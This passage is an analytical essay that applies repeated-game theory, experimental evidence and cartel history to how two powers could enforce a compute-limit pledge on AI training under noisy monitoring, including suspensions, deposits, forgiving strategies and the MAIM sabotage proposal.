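| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.10 | none | 13 | 9 | 7 |

Patience matters most when the alarm is poor, because much of the punishment then lies years away and an impatient government gives those years little weight. It hardly matters when the alarm is good, since the punishment is over within months. As patience increases and δ approaches 1, the required length falls toward g/(q − (1 + g)p), which is 1.18 quarters in the example.

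### Two limits on a sanction

Let F be the loss that any sanction, not only a suspension, imposes on a power, again in quarters' worth of compliance. In the example, raising F by one unit deters a temptation 0.45 larger, but a compliant power also loses an extra 0.05 per quarter on average. A sanction of 1.11 is just enough to deter the assumed temptation of 0.5. Powers unsure of each other's temptation might double the sanction, which would deter temptations up to 1 but raise each power's average loss from about 0.06 to 0.11 per quarter.

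They cannot keep raising it, because each power must also want to join. Let m be the net value of membership, meaning how much more a power gets per quarter from mutual compliance than from staying outside. A power that intends to comply joins only if the expected cost of false alarms, pF, is no more than m. Deterrence requires (q − p)F ≥ g, so F has to satisfy

g/(q − p) ≤ F ≤ m/p.

If staying outside means an open race worth 0, then m = 1 and F can be anywhere between 1.11 and 20. An F that satisfies both limits exists only if L ≥ 1 + g/m. When m = 1, this is the familiar condition L ≥ 1 + g.

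The condition is much harder to meet for a power that expects to win the race, or that sees little point in a pledge while other developers stay outside. If membership is worth only 0.1 per quarter to it, F can be at most 2. If membership is worth 0.05, F can be at most 1, which is too small to deter cheating, so no sanction will both attract this power and keep it compliant. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 would raise that limit from 1 to 5. Raising the detection rate would lower the minimum sanction but not change the maximum.

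Without a court, a power can leave the agreement when the alarm sounds rather than accept the sanction, so F also cannot exceed what the rest of the agreement is worth to it. With m = 1 and δ = 0.95, this limit is about 9.7, the harm that grim trigger inflicts. With m = 0.1, it is just under 1, so a power would sign a treaty with a sanction of 1.11 but leave at the first alarm.

### The temptation to forgive

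As noted earlier, mutual suspension also has a weakness because both powers would gain by cancelling it. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to say that the threat of mutual violation sustains cooperation, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation would have no reason to give it up after one cheated once.

Their test for a credible plan compares the situations the plan can lead to. A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these situations is worse for both players than another. Mutual suspension fails the test because both powers would prefer a quarter of compliance. One weakness of the test, as *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out, is that a plan to repeat the equilibrium of the single encounter forever passes it. For the two powers, that plan would be a permanent race, which passes only because the plan contains nothing better.

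Farrell initially conjectured that no outcome better than the race could survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986; published 1989) disproved this using punishments that always benefit the punisher.

The solution is a kind of penance in which the offender complies for a set time while the other player violates, and then both return to compliance. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again. In the example, a quarter of penance gives the offender −0.5 and the punisher 1.5. Forgiving would give the punisher only 1, so it will not agree to forgive.

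The offender must also prefer penance to refusal. Assume perfect monitoring for now. A violation gains the offender 0.5 immediately, and one quarter of penance lowers its payoff by 1.5 in the next quarter, so the threat deters when 1.5δ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 1/3. An offender who refuses penance avoids a loss of 0.5 in that quarter but faces the same penance in the next one. It therefore accepts if −0.5 now, followed by compliance worth 1 per quarter, is worth at least 0, which again requires δ ≥ 1/3. Grim trigger had the same cutoff. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, report that this is true of the prisoner's dilemma generally, so the players lose nothing there by ruling out mutual punishment.

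In other games, fewer agreements survive renegotiation. In a simple Cournot market, where two firms choose quantities, the formulas in Farrell and Maskin imply that full collusion survives only if each firm gets more than one ninth of the joint profit. For two firms that compete on price, the threshold is almost a third. This may matter for compute pledges, because a power can likewise exceed a limit by any amount. The folk theorem allows very lopsided bargains, but the stronger party may be unable to punish the weaker one without giving up part of its own large share.

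*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repairs it with slightly stricter conditions. The calculation for the two powers does not depend on that proof. Applying Farrell and Maskin's concepts to a treaty with many members is a more serious problem. They doubt that the concepts suit more than two players, because some players could renegotiate without the rest.

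Forgiveness may also be less tempting than these models assume. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Rabin assumes that others will probably distrust the promises of a player who has already cheated. In some games this allows much more cooperation, presumably because an offer to start over is no longer convincing. In other games it rules out efficient outcomes that the earlier theories allow.

Under a compute pledge, penance would mean that the innocent power trains the forbidden models while the offender holds back, which might give the innocent power a lasting lead. A government that feared such a lead would refuse, regardless of the calculated loss of 1.5. Penance would also cause some dangerous training, which is a problem if the pledge is meant to prevent it.

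### Who set off the alarm

Farrell and Maskin also assume that players observe each other's actions without error. With the joint alarm in the example, neither power could know which of them should do penance. An inspectorate that reported on each power separately would solve this problem even if its reports were often wrong.

Suppose each power has its own alarm, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 as before, and the two alarms err independently. A power whose alarm sounds does one quarter of penance, and another if its alarm sounds again in that quarter. If both alarms sound in an ordinary quarter, neither power does penance. At δ = 0.95 this deters violations, and the agreement is worth 0.957 to each power. If both powers instead suspended compliance after either alarm, they would have twice as many occasions to punish, and the value could not exceed 0.886.

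Penance still wastes value, because the two payoffs add up to 1 in a quarter of penance and to 2 in a quarter of compliance. A payment can avoid this waste. False alarms remain as frequent, but they move value from one power to the other. Wolitzky describes a rule under which each player whose signal is bad pays the other, and a refusal to pay ends cooperation for good. In the example, the payment is g/(q − p), or 1.11 quarters' worth of compliance. A compliant power pays this about once in five years and receives it as often, so on average it loses nothing and the agreement is worth its full value of 1.

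Attribution does not have to be very accurate. Suppose one power's violation also raises the chance w that the other power's alarm sounds, perhaps because the violator bought smuggled chips through the other country. The violator then pays F with probability q but receives F with probability w, so the payment must satisfy (q − w)F ≥ g. If w rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the payment has to rise from 1.11 to 5. Two patient powers could still accept that, even though the other power's alarm would sound almost as often as the violator's. If w equals q, no payment works, because the violator would expect to receive as much as it paid.

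This is the simplest form of a condition in the folk theorem of Levine and colleagues, which requires the signals to distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Levin explains that the theorem also requires each player's conduct to affect the odds of the public signals.

Transfers also remove much of the temptation to renegotiate, because the power owed a payment would object to cancelling it. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) studies equilibria in which every possible future is efficient, and notes that the players in such an equilibrium can never unanimously prefer another one, whatever has happened.

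The powers would still argue about who sets off more false alarms. A power with many more data centres will probably set off more false alarms, as the calculation for 500 facilities suggested, and so pay more than it receives even if it never cheats. The recipient of a payment gains from an alarm and may try to cause one, for example by planting evidence, so neither power should control the evidence against the other.

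### Deposits, chips and graduated sanctions

A promise to pay after an alarm works only if the accused power would rather pay than leave the treaty. Deposits can help because both powers hand the money to a third party at the start. The power for which membership is worth only 0.1 per quarter would refuse to pay 1.11 after an alarm, but it could not recover a forfeited deposit of that size by leaving. It would also be willing to post a new deposit, because it would get that one back on leaving unless another alarm sounded first. The treaty would have to delay withdrawals of deposits, or a power could violate the treaty and take its money out before the alarm.

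Deposits help even when nobody can tell who violated the agreement. Both powers could forfeit 1.11 after a joint alarm, with the money going to a country or fund outside the agreement. They would lose as much as under the best suspension, but neither would resume forbidden training. This difference doesn't affect their payoffs, but it may matter most to everyone else. With two-quarter suspensions, the powers break the compute limit in about 9 percent of quarters even when the agreement works as intended.

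The table compares four responses in the example. It shows how one alarm affects each power, measured in quarters' worth of compliance as of the quarter when the alarm sounds.

| Response | Alarm | Accused power | Other power | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-quarter suspension | joint | −1.70 | −1.70 | 0.915 |
| Both deposits go to a third party | joint | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0.944 |
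| One quarter of penance | separate | −1.45 | +0.54 | 0.957 |
| Deposit goes to the other power | separate | −1.11 | +1.11 | 1 |

The payment stages of such an agreement need careful design. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) studies repeated games with payments and finds that simple rules that stay the same from period to period usually survive renegotiation. It stresses that much depends on when the parties can renegotiate, since each period has separate stages for payments and actions. If the two powers could jointly instruct the custodian after a joint alarm, they would ask for both deposits back, and a third country expecting the money would have good reason to object.

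The weak point of deposits is the custodian, who has to be beyond the reach of two powerful governments. Deposits also assume that money can offset the temptation to break the pledge. A lead in military AI may be worth more to a government than any deposit it could afford to post, and in that case the first limit on F cannot be met in practice.

Cutting off access to chips more directly targets what the violator wants, because it reduces the ability to train large models. A supplier could withhold new chips from the accused power for a few quarters and let its permitted work continue on existing ones. This would hurt the accused far more than the supplier, so the supplier would have less reason to forgive than under mutual suspension. However, the supplier's chip companies would lose sales and might press for an early end. The sanction works only against a power that imports chips, so the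 importer would need a different threat to deter the supplier. Repeated false alarms would also give the importer a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the sanction ineffective.

A treaty could instead begin with small sanctions and increase them if alarms continued. In the example, the first alarm must still carry some penalty. If punishment came only after a second alarm in the following quarter, a power with a clean record would risk almost nothing by violating once, and even permanent punishment after the second alarm would be too weak to deter it. Even a sanction of 4 for the second alarm would allow the first sanction to fall only from 1.11 to 0.97, because a power that complied after the first alarm would have just a 5 percent chance of setting off the second.

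The case for graduated sanctions depends on uncertainty about whether the other side is violating. The government in the earlier example thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its rival is violating. One alarm raises this to 9 percent, a second to 50 percent and a third to 91 percent, assuming that any violation would be ongoing and that false alarms are independent. Severe sanctions are therefore easier to defend after the third alarm than after the first. But a faulty sensor or a harmless workload with a regular cycle could cause all three alarms, so someone should check for such causes before the penalty rises.

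### Sabotage

The harshest response under discussion is to attack the violator's AI programme. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other would retaliate. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises their argument, a state's rivals would see an attempt to build superintelligence as a danger to themselves, whether it succeeded or ran out of control, and would threaten or carry out sabotage, for example by cyberattack.

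Unlike the other sanctions, sabotage can take away the gain from a violation as well as punish it. The saboteur may also feel safer afterwards and so have less reason to forgive. Suspension offers neither advantage, and it is useless if a power cannot restart its own development in time to matter.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends more on evidence than nuclear deterrence does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that the core threat in MAIM is preventive sabotage rather than retaliation. A state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but it has to sabotage a project before the project is finished, when the evidence is still uncertain. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recalls an older proposal for an agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal assumed that states could see dangerous progress and interrupt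 it in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems, and sabotage under MAIM relies on much the same assumption.

At the error rates in the example, sabotage after every alarm would mean attacking an innocent country about once every five years. Suppose that the victim retaliates, the agreement ends, and each power suffers damage worth a further 20 quarters of compliance. The value of the arrangement then falls from the 0.51 of grim trigger to about 0.03. To keep it at 0.95, false alarms could occur no more than once in about 185 years, or once in about 565 years if the damage were worth 100 quarters. These figures are only illustrations, but there is no evidence that any monitor yet described is this reliable across a whole country.

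A government could wait for stronger evidence than one alarm, but it might be too afraid to. It strikes when the chance of guilt times the harm from inaction exceeds the chance of innocence times the harm from a mistaken strike. After one alarm has raised its estimate of guilt from 1 to 9 percent, it will strike if it thinks that ignoring a real bid for dominance would be about ten times as bad as attacking an innocent rival. MAIM assumes that states see such a bid as a threat to their survival, so this ratio is not far-fetched. Yet ten out of eleven such strikes would hit an innocent country.

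Wildeford rejects the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The claim about equilibrium seems too sweeping. If sabotage reliably stopped every forbidden project and had little downside for the saboteur, no state would gain by starting one, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. The claim about miscalculation is much stronger, and it follows from the error rates alone.

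The defenders reply that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the original argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states can choose only whether to manage the threat, which may deter rivals without any attack. The Center for AI Safety lists clear escalation protocols, data centres far from cities and transparency about AI infrastructure as conditions for stability. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the proposal also includes mutual inspections to reduce mistaken attacks.

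These measures address the right quantities, because inspections and transparency lower the false-alarm rate, while remote sites and agreed escalation limit the damage from a mistake. A cyberattack that spoiled one training run and caused the target a loss equal to two quarters' worth of compliance would fall within the two limits on F, if the target accepted it without retaliating. The target is most likely to do so if both sides have agreed beforehand on what evidence justifies an attack and how far it may go. Such an agreement would require much of the same monitoring and negotiation as a compute pledge.

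## Forgiving strategies, and how they fare in experiments and cartels

Two powers without an agreed rule for responding to alarms might answer each other in kind. The best-known strategy of this type is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move (Axelrod, 2000). Tit for tat won both computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, but its success depended on players seeing each other's moves correctly.

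### How one misreading starts a feud

Suppose powers A and B both follow tit for tat. In the first quarter both comply, but A wrongly concludes that B violated its pledge. This is the only mistake either power makes.

| Quarter | Power A | Power B | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies | complies | A misreads B's conduct |
| 2 | violates | complies | A answers a violation that never happened |
| 3 | complies | violates | B answers A's real violation, and A copies B's compliance |
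| 4 | violates | complies | A answers B's real violation, and B copies A's compliance |

The powers go on taking turns like this, each earning 1.5 in one quarter and −0.5 in the next, for an average of 0.5.

Only another error can end the feud. If B fails to notice one of A's violations, both comply in the next quarter. If A instead misreads B's compliance a second time, both violate, and they keep violating until one of them mistakes a violation for compliance and the alternation resumes. When every reading has the same small chance of being wrong, the powers spend equal time in each of the four outcomes in the long run. The average payoff is (1 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.5, which is half the payoff from steady compliance.

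Making errors rarer does not raise this average, because it lengthens feuds as much as it lengthens peace. Each lasts about 50 quarters at an error rate of 1 percent per reading, and about 100 at half a percent.

Most monitors are more likely to err in one direction than the other. If each power has its own alarm, with false-alarm rate p and detection rate q, strict tit for tat makes each power violate in a share p/(1 + p − q) of quarters in the long run, and its average payoff is 1 minus that share. A better detector can therefore make the agreement worse. With p = 0.05, raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the average payoff from 0.909 to 0.5, because the powers then detect and retaliate against almost every violation, which keeps feuds going.

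### How much to forgive

Generous tit for tat ends feuds by forgiving each apparent violation with probability f. With perfect monitoring and very patient powers, a single violation gains the violator 0.5 and then loses it 1.5 with probability 1 − f, because the other power's retaliation turns a payoff of 1 into −0.5. Violating brings no expected net gain as long as 1.5(1 − f) ≥ 0.5, so f can be at most two thirds.

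For other payoffs, the limit is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff from violating alone, R from mutual compliance, P from mutual violation and S from complying alone. The first expression guards against a single violation and the second against permanent violation. Both equal two thirds in the example. A power that forgave 80 percent of violations would invite exploitation. A rival that always violated would average 1.2 per quarter, while the forgiving power would lose 0.4.

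Under noisy monitoring, a strategy can forgive less often, because some violations already go unpunished. The condition becomes 1.5δ(q − p)(1 − f) ≥ 0.5. The next table shows the long-run average payoffs at p = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, where the generous version forgives as often as this condition allows.

| Detection rate q | Strict tit for tat | Largest share of alarms to forgive | Generous tit for tat |
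|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 22% | 0.940 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 53% | 0.964 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 59% | 0.968 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 61% | 0.970 |
| 0.99 | 0.167 | 63% | 0.971 |

With forgiveness, better detection helps again. But the two-thirds rule would be a serious mistake with the alarm in the example, which already misses half of all violations. If a power forgave two thirds of the alarms it received, a rival that always violated would average 1.25, compared with 0.975 for one that always complied.

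Generous tit for tat is worth 0.944 with this alarm, discounted from the start of the agreement as in earlier sections. This equals the ceiling for joint suspensions, 1 − g/(L − 1), but is less than the 0.957 available from penance, even though both rules use separate alarms for each power.

Forgiveness also makes retaliation more credible. Under strict tit for tat at q = 0.5, a power that retaliates gains 0.5 now but expects to lose about 0.64 when its rival retaliates in turn, so it would rather let the violation pass. At the largest permitted share of forgiveness, the gain equals the loss, so the power is indifferent between following the rule and abandoning it.

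### Contrition and second chances

A power may also break a limit by accident, for instance when a faulty counter lets a training run go on too long. Under contrite tit for tat, the power at fault accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. Both then comply again, so the accident disrupts cooperation for two quarters but doesn't set off a cycle of retaliation.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared contrition with generosity when players make random errors in carrying out their choices. They found a generous version of tit for tat highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and favored the contrite version against players who had. Their third candidate, Pavlov, changes its choice whenever its previous payoff was low. In the example, a rival that always violated could exploit Pavlov, because Pavlov would return to compliance every second quarter. The rival's payoff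 would average 0.75 and Pavlov's −0.25.

Contrition doesn't help when the error is in the monitoring. In the feud above, A believes that it punished B justly, and B knows that it did nothing wrong. Neither sees reason to accept retaliation, so they keep retaliating in turn, as before. They can escape if both accept a published finding, right or wrong, about who must make amends. The accused power then does the penance described in the previous section. A power that could influence the findings could exploit this rule.

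A third approach is to wait for more evidence. Under tit for two tats, a power violates once after two apparent violations in a row. With the example's alarm, it would punish an innocent rival only about once in 400 quarters. But even with perfect monitoring, a rival could violate every second quarter without being punished, for an average payoff of 1.25. With q = 0.5, a rival that violated every quarter would also gain, averaging about 1.12, because the alarm would sound twice in a row only a quarter of the time.

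Waiting for a second alarm before punishing can still deter defection if the punishment is long and accidents are common enough. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a version of grim trigger that stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which either player has defected. Without errors, a single defection goes unpunished, so each player would defect in the first round. With errors, that defection is risky because an accident in the next round would end cooperation. With their most favourable payoffs and δ = 7/8, this strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 percent. In the compute example, the temptation is larger and a second false alarm follows the first only 5 percent of the time, so the risk is too small to deter a first defection.

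### How people play when signals are noisy

In the laboratory, experimenters can set the noise and payoffs exactly. Aoyagi and Fréchette ran twelve sessions with 240 students at Ohio State University. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9 (δ = 0.9). Both players saw the same number, which was lower on average when someone had defected, and the experimenters varied only how noisy that number was.

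The table uses their scale, on which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, as in the compute example. The temptation was one third on that scale. The second column shows how far one defection moved the signal, in standard deviations of the noise.

| Treatment | Shift caused by one defection | Theoretical maximum | What subjects earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 1 | 0.845 |
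| Low noise | 1.4 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium noise | 0.35 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High noise | 0.14 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 0.270 |
| Random partner every round | – | 0 | 0.418 |

The last row helps explain why subjects did better than theory allows when noise was high. They earned about as much when the experimenters gave them a random, anonymous partner each round, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fear of punishment can hardly explain cooperation with partners they could not identify, so some subjects were probably willing to cooperate anyway. That willingness faded with experience, as earnings fell over the session in treatments where theory does not allow cooperation and rose in the others. Two governments that saw early compliance under poor monitoring could easily mistake this kind of goodwill for effective deterrence.

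Fudenberg and colleagues looked more closely at forgiveness. Their 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but saw only the other player's move after any reversal. In the terms used for compute pledges, the detection rate for intended defections was therefore 87.5 percent and the false-alarm rate was 12.5 percent.

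The four treatments had temptations of 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.33 on the compute example's scale. Subjects cooperated in 32 percent of rounds at a temptation of 2, where permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and in 49, 61 and 59 percent at the other three, respectively. The next table shows how subjects responded to different error rates when the temptation was 0.33.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after starting to punish |
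|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Noise made people much slower to retaliate. Many subjects wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. But subjects were somewhat less lenient at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16, a result Fudenberg and colleagues could not explain.

To see which strategies scored best, they simulated each one against their estimate of the mix the subjects used. With the lowest temptation to defect and the higher error rate, tit for two tats scored 29.7 points, strict tit for tat 29.0, ordinary grim trigger 24.0 and permanent defection 21.0. Strict tit for tat did better than the analysis of feuds might suggest, partly because games averaged only eight rounds and many of its opponents were forgiving.

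Lenient strategies also succeeded partly because nobody seems to have tried two strategies that would have exploited them. One, which defected once at the start and then played tit for two tats, would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use. At a temptation of 1, a similar strategy would have beaten the best cooperative strategy by about 5 percent. Students had to guess how forgiving each new partner was, whereas a government could read the forgiveness clause in a treaty and plan to exploit it.

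Even when the temptation to defect was lowest, an estimated 23 percent of subjects always defected, although this earned them less than any other strategy in use. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who expect defection rarely try cooperation and so never learn that their expectation is wrong. A power in an AI race could make the same mistake, and it would not have a series of new partners with whom to discover it.

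Subjects also kept cooperating in a later experiment that held the game fixed and changed only what players could observe. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, noisy public and noisy private monitoring. Under both kinds of noise, subjects used more complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage from the noise.

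### An experiment that favours permanent punishment

Subjects in another experiment seem to have forgiven much less. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, had 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst play as pairs of firms for 33 rounds. Demand was high in 20 percent of rounds, normal in 60 percent and low in 20 percent. In the treatment with imperfect monitoring, a player who restricted output and earned a poor profit could not tell whether demand had been low or the partner had cheated when demand was normal.

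Rojas used two sets of payoffs. When players could work out what their partners had done, both restricted output in 51 to 71 percent of rounds, depending on the payoffs and on how much they knew about demand. When they could not, both did so in 31 percent of rounds with one set of payoffs and 41 percent with the other. Knowing demand in advance did not increase collusion, and with one set of payoffs it reduced it.

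In this experiment, a low price occurred with probability 0.2 if both players restricted output and 0.8 if one cheated, so L was 4. The two sets of payoffs gave temptations of about 1.26 and 0.64. With δ at 0.75, the formulas for suspensions imply that even permanent punishment could not deter cheating under the larger temptation, while a three-round suspension could deter it under the smaller one. Rojas reaches the same conclusions directly from the cartel model.

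Subjects' behaviour did not follow these differences closely. With both sets of payoffs, the best-fitting rule was permanent punishment after a low price, although theory allowed a short price war in one case and ruled out collusion in the other. Rojas concludes that people revert to competition permanently more often than for a fixed time.

The players may not have stopped cooperating permanently. After the first low price that should have set off a permanent price war, both players still restricted output in 33 percent of rounds with one set of payoffs and 43 percent with the other, down from 73 percent with either set before it. Cooperation also declined over the session in every treatment, and a gradual decline can look more like a permanent switch than like a short price war followed by recovery. The rules that Rojas fitted to these data did not include one that waits for a second bad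 signal, so the analysis could not have detected the kind of leniency that Fudenberg and colleagues found.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if people forgive an isolated bad signal but rarely restore trust once they have lost it. Fudenberg and colleagues found some support for this. When the error rate was 1/8 and the temptation to defect was lowest, subjects forgave 66 percent of first defections but returned to cooperation in only 32 percent of the rounds after they had begun to punish. In an agreement between governments, restarting after a suspension would then matter at least as much as the decision to suspend.

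### The railroad cartel

The best-known field evidence comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s. Its prices moved between high and low periods, so it was a natural place to look for the price wars that Green and Porter's theory predicts.

Porter and later Ellison studied the cartel's records, and Aoyagi and Fréchette summarise their findings. Porter's 1983 study treated the state of the market as a random draw in each period. This let him estimate when the railroads were cooperating, but it did not explain why they stopped. It also fitted the theory imperfectly, because once a price war of fixed length has begun, another week of low prices should be likely. Later researchers used models in which the state of the market depends on its previous state, and in 1985 Porter returned to the question of what triggered the wars.

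Ellison's 1994 study found that in cooperative periods the railroads behaved much more like a monopoly than earlier estimates had suggested. Those estimates had put their behaviour close to ordinary competition among a few firms. Ellison also identified several factors that helped set off price wars. However, the punishment he estimated was too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs that some railroads had secretly cut their prices.

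In Green and Porter's model, bad luck causes every price war, so every alarm is false, but if Ellison is right, some of the railroads' suspicions were justified. Weak punishment could explain the secret price-cutting, since firms with little to fear would have been tempted to cheat. The cartel would then resemble an agreement that its members sometimes break, rather than one they always keep, as in the model.

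Rojas doubts that these records can settle the matter, because the data are limited and researchers could not control the other influences on prices. Most studies have therefore tested only whether the market switched between high and low prices. He also questions whether temporary price wars in real markets are evidence for Green and Porter's theory, since permanent punishment best fitted his own experimental data. This second doubt seems weaker, because his subjects could send only one message from a fixed menu before play began, while the railroads could negotiate an end to a price war through a standing committee. Price wars could therefore be temporary in real markets even if they were lasting in his experiment.

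### What carries over to states and AI laboratories

The students in these experiments knew the payoffs, the error rates and the chance of another round. Two governments would have to estimate all three, and each might suspect the other of lying about them. The students also got to practise. Those in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues usually played about ten games in 90 minutes, averaged 1.3 seconds per decision and earned about $22, but their learning was still incomplete. A government might face its first serious alarm with no practice and far more to lose.

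The railroads resemble AI companies more than the students do, because they were large organisations with real money at stake and a long relationship. But they could later recover the profit they lost in a price war, and none of them could gain permanent control of the industry through a few weeks of secret price-cutting, as a laboratory might hope to do with a secret training run. Neither example therefore shows how parties behave when a single missed violation might be decisive.

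The direction of people's responses in these experiments is more likely to carry over to governments than the size. Clearer signals led to more cooperation in both Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment and Rojas's, and people often hesitated to punish a first bad signal when they knew that errors were common. Governments would have other reasons to hesitate, such as the harm a suspension would do at home and the fear of provoking a rival.

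A treaty that assumes prompt punishment could fail because of this hesitation. In the three treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, subjects let 63 to 67 percent of first defections pass. In the compute example, two powers with a two-quarter suspension can ignore at most about 36 percent of alarms and still deter violations. If they ignored alarms at random as often as the subjects let defections pass, they would need suspensions of four or five quarters. If they ignored mainly the alarms that followed real violations, because the violator was better at producing excuses, even those suspensions would be too short.

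## From private suspicion to a shared finding

In most of the calculations so far, both powers saw the same alarm and stopped complying together. But a government's best evidence about a rival often comes from a private source, such as an informant or an intercepted message. If the government punishes the rival based on that evidence, the punishment looks like a violation to the rival. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the complexity of games with private monitoring to the players' lack of common information.

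Suppose each power watches the other with its own alarm, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. The alarms err independently, and neither power sees the other's. Both powers follow grim trigger. In the first quarter both comply, and power A's alarm sounds. If A trusts that B is following the same rule, A knows the alarm is false. A also knows there is a 0.95 probability that B's alarm stayed silent, in which case B will comply next quarter. But A would believe the same things if its own alarm had stayed silent. So if A prefers to comply after a quiet quarter, it also prefers to comply after an alarm.

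In this example, violating from then on would be worth as much to A as about 2.7 quarters of compliance, while complying for one more quarter before violating would be worth about 3.4. A therefore ignores the alarm, and because B can foresee this, the threat does not deter B. If the alarm had been public, A would have punished even a false one because it would have expected B to stop complying too.

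Some evidence is strong enough to avoid this problem. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, studied two firms that each see their own price, distorted by noise that never exceeds a fixed limit. A firm that sees a price too low for an honest rival to have caused knows that the rival cheated. It then floods the market, and the rival learns from this that punishment has begun. If the noise is small enough, the firms can collude fully with no more patience than they would need under perfect monitoring. Few signals about compute are that conclusive, because innocent work can produce most suspicious readings.

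Doubt about the other party can also give a player reason to act on a bad signal. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) describes a solution by Sekiguchi in which each player secretly decides by lottery whether to start with grim trigger or to defect from the beginning. A bad signal is then evidence that the partner chose to defect.

### When both sides see almost the same thing

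If an inspectorate sends its findings to each capital separately, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a complying power that receives an alarm should think there is a 17 percent chance that the other received an all-clear. The chance is much higher than 1 percent because all-clears are so common that even rare copying errors produce a fair share of the alarms.

In *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2002), Mailath and Morris showed that a threat that works with public signals can fail with private ones, however closely the private signals agree. Grim trigger fails this way for some payoffs and error rates. A power that received an alarm years ago, and has since seen evidence that its rival is complying, may decide that the alarm was a copying error. It would then rather comply again than keep punishing.

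Their later work found that the reliable rules are essentially those with bounded recall, where everyone's actions depend only on a fixed number of recent signals. A disagreement about an old signal therefore eventually stops mattering. The two-quarter suspension lacks bounded recall because the powers ignore alarms while it lasts. If alarms sounded every quarter for ten years, a power could work out whether it should now be complying only if it knew when the run began. Two powers that disagreed about the first alarm could stay on different schedules for the whole ten years.

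The powers could instead comply after every quiet quarter and violate after every alarm. If the alarm is as likely to sound when both violate as when one does, suspensions last two quarters on average and the agreement is worth 0.917, about the same as with fixed two-quarter suspensions. With a 1 percent copying error, it is still worth about 0.90. A power that receives an all-clear would lose about 0.71 by violating, more than the 0.5 it would gain. A power that receives an alarm would lose only 0.12, so it has good reason to join the suspension.

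### Rules that do not depend on what the other side saw

The generous tit for tat described earlier can still work if the powers' alarms are independent of each other. When each power forgives as often as it can while still deterring violations, the gain from a violation exactly equals the expected loss from retaliation, whatever the other power has seen or is about to do. Neither power therefore has to guess what the other believes.

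*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski 2004) calls an equilibrium belief-free when each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other has privately observed. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki 1999) used such strategies to prove a folk theorem for patient players with accurate private monitoring.

These strategies are fragile because each power is only just willing to follow them. If B's temptation is 0.55 instead of 0.5, B gains by violating every quarter. If A tries to prevent this by forgiving fewer alarms and B's temptation really is 0.5, B will strictly prefer to comply every quarter, even when it is supposed to punish A. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how opponents behave can upset them. Ely and colleagues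 found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free strategies cannot support the full range of payoffs in the folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes. This matters for a compute limit because a power can choose how far to exceed it, not only whether to comply.

### Telling the other side

The more obvious answer is for the powers to tell each other what they have seen. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, proved folk theorems for games in which players voluntarily report their private signals. Because everyone hears the reports, the players can base punishments on them, but each player needs a reason to report truthfully.

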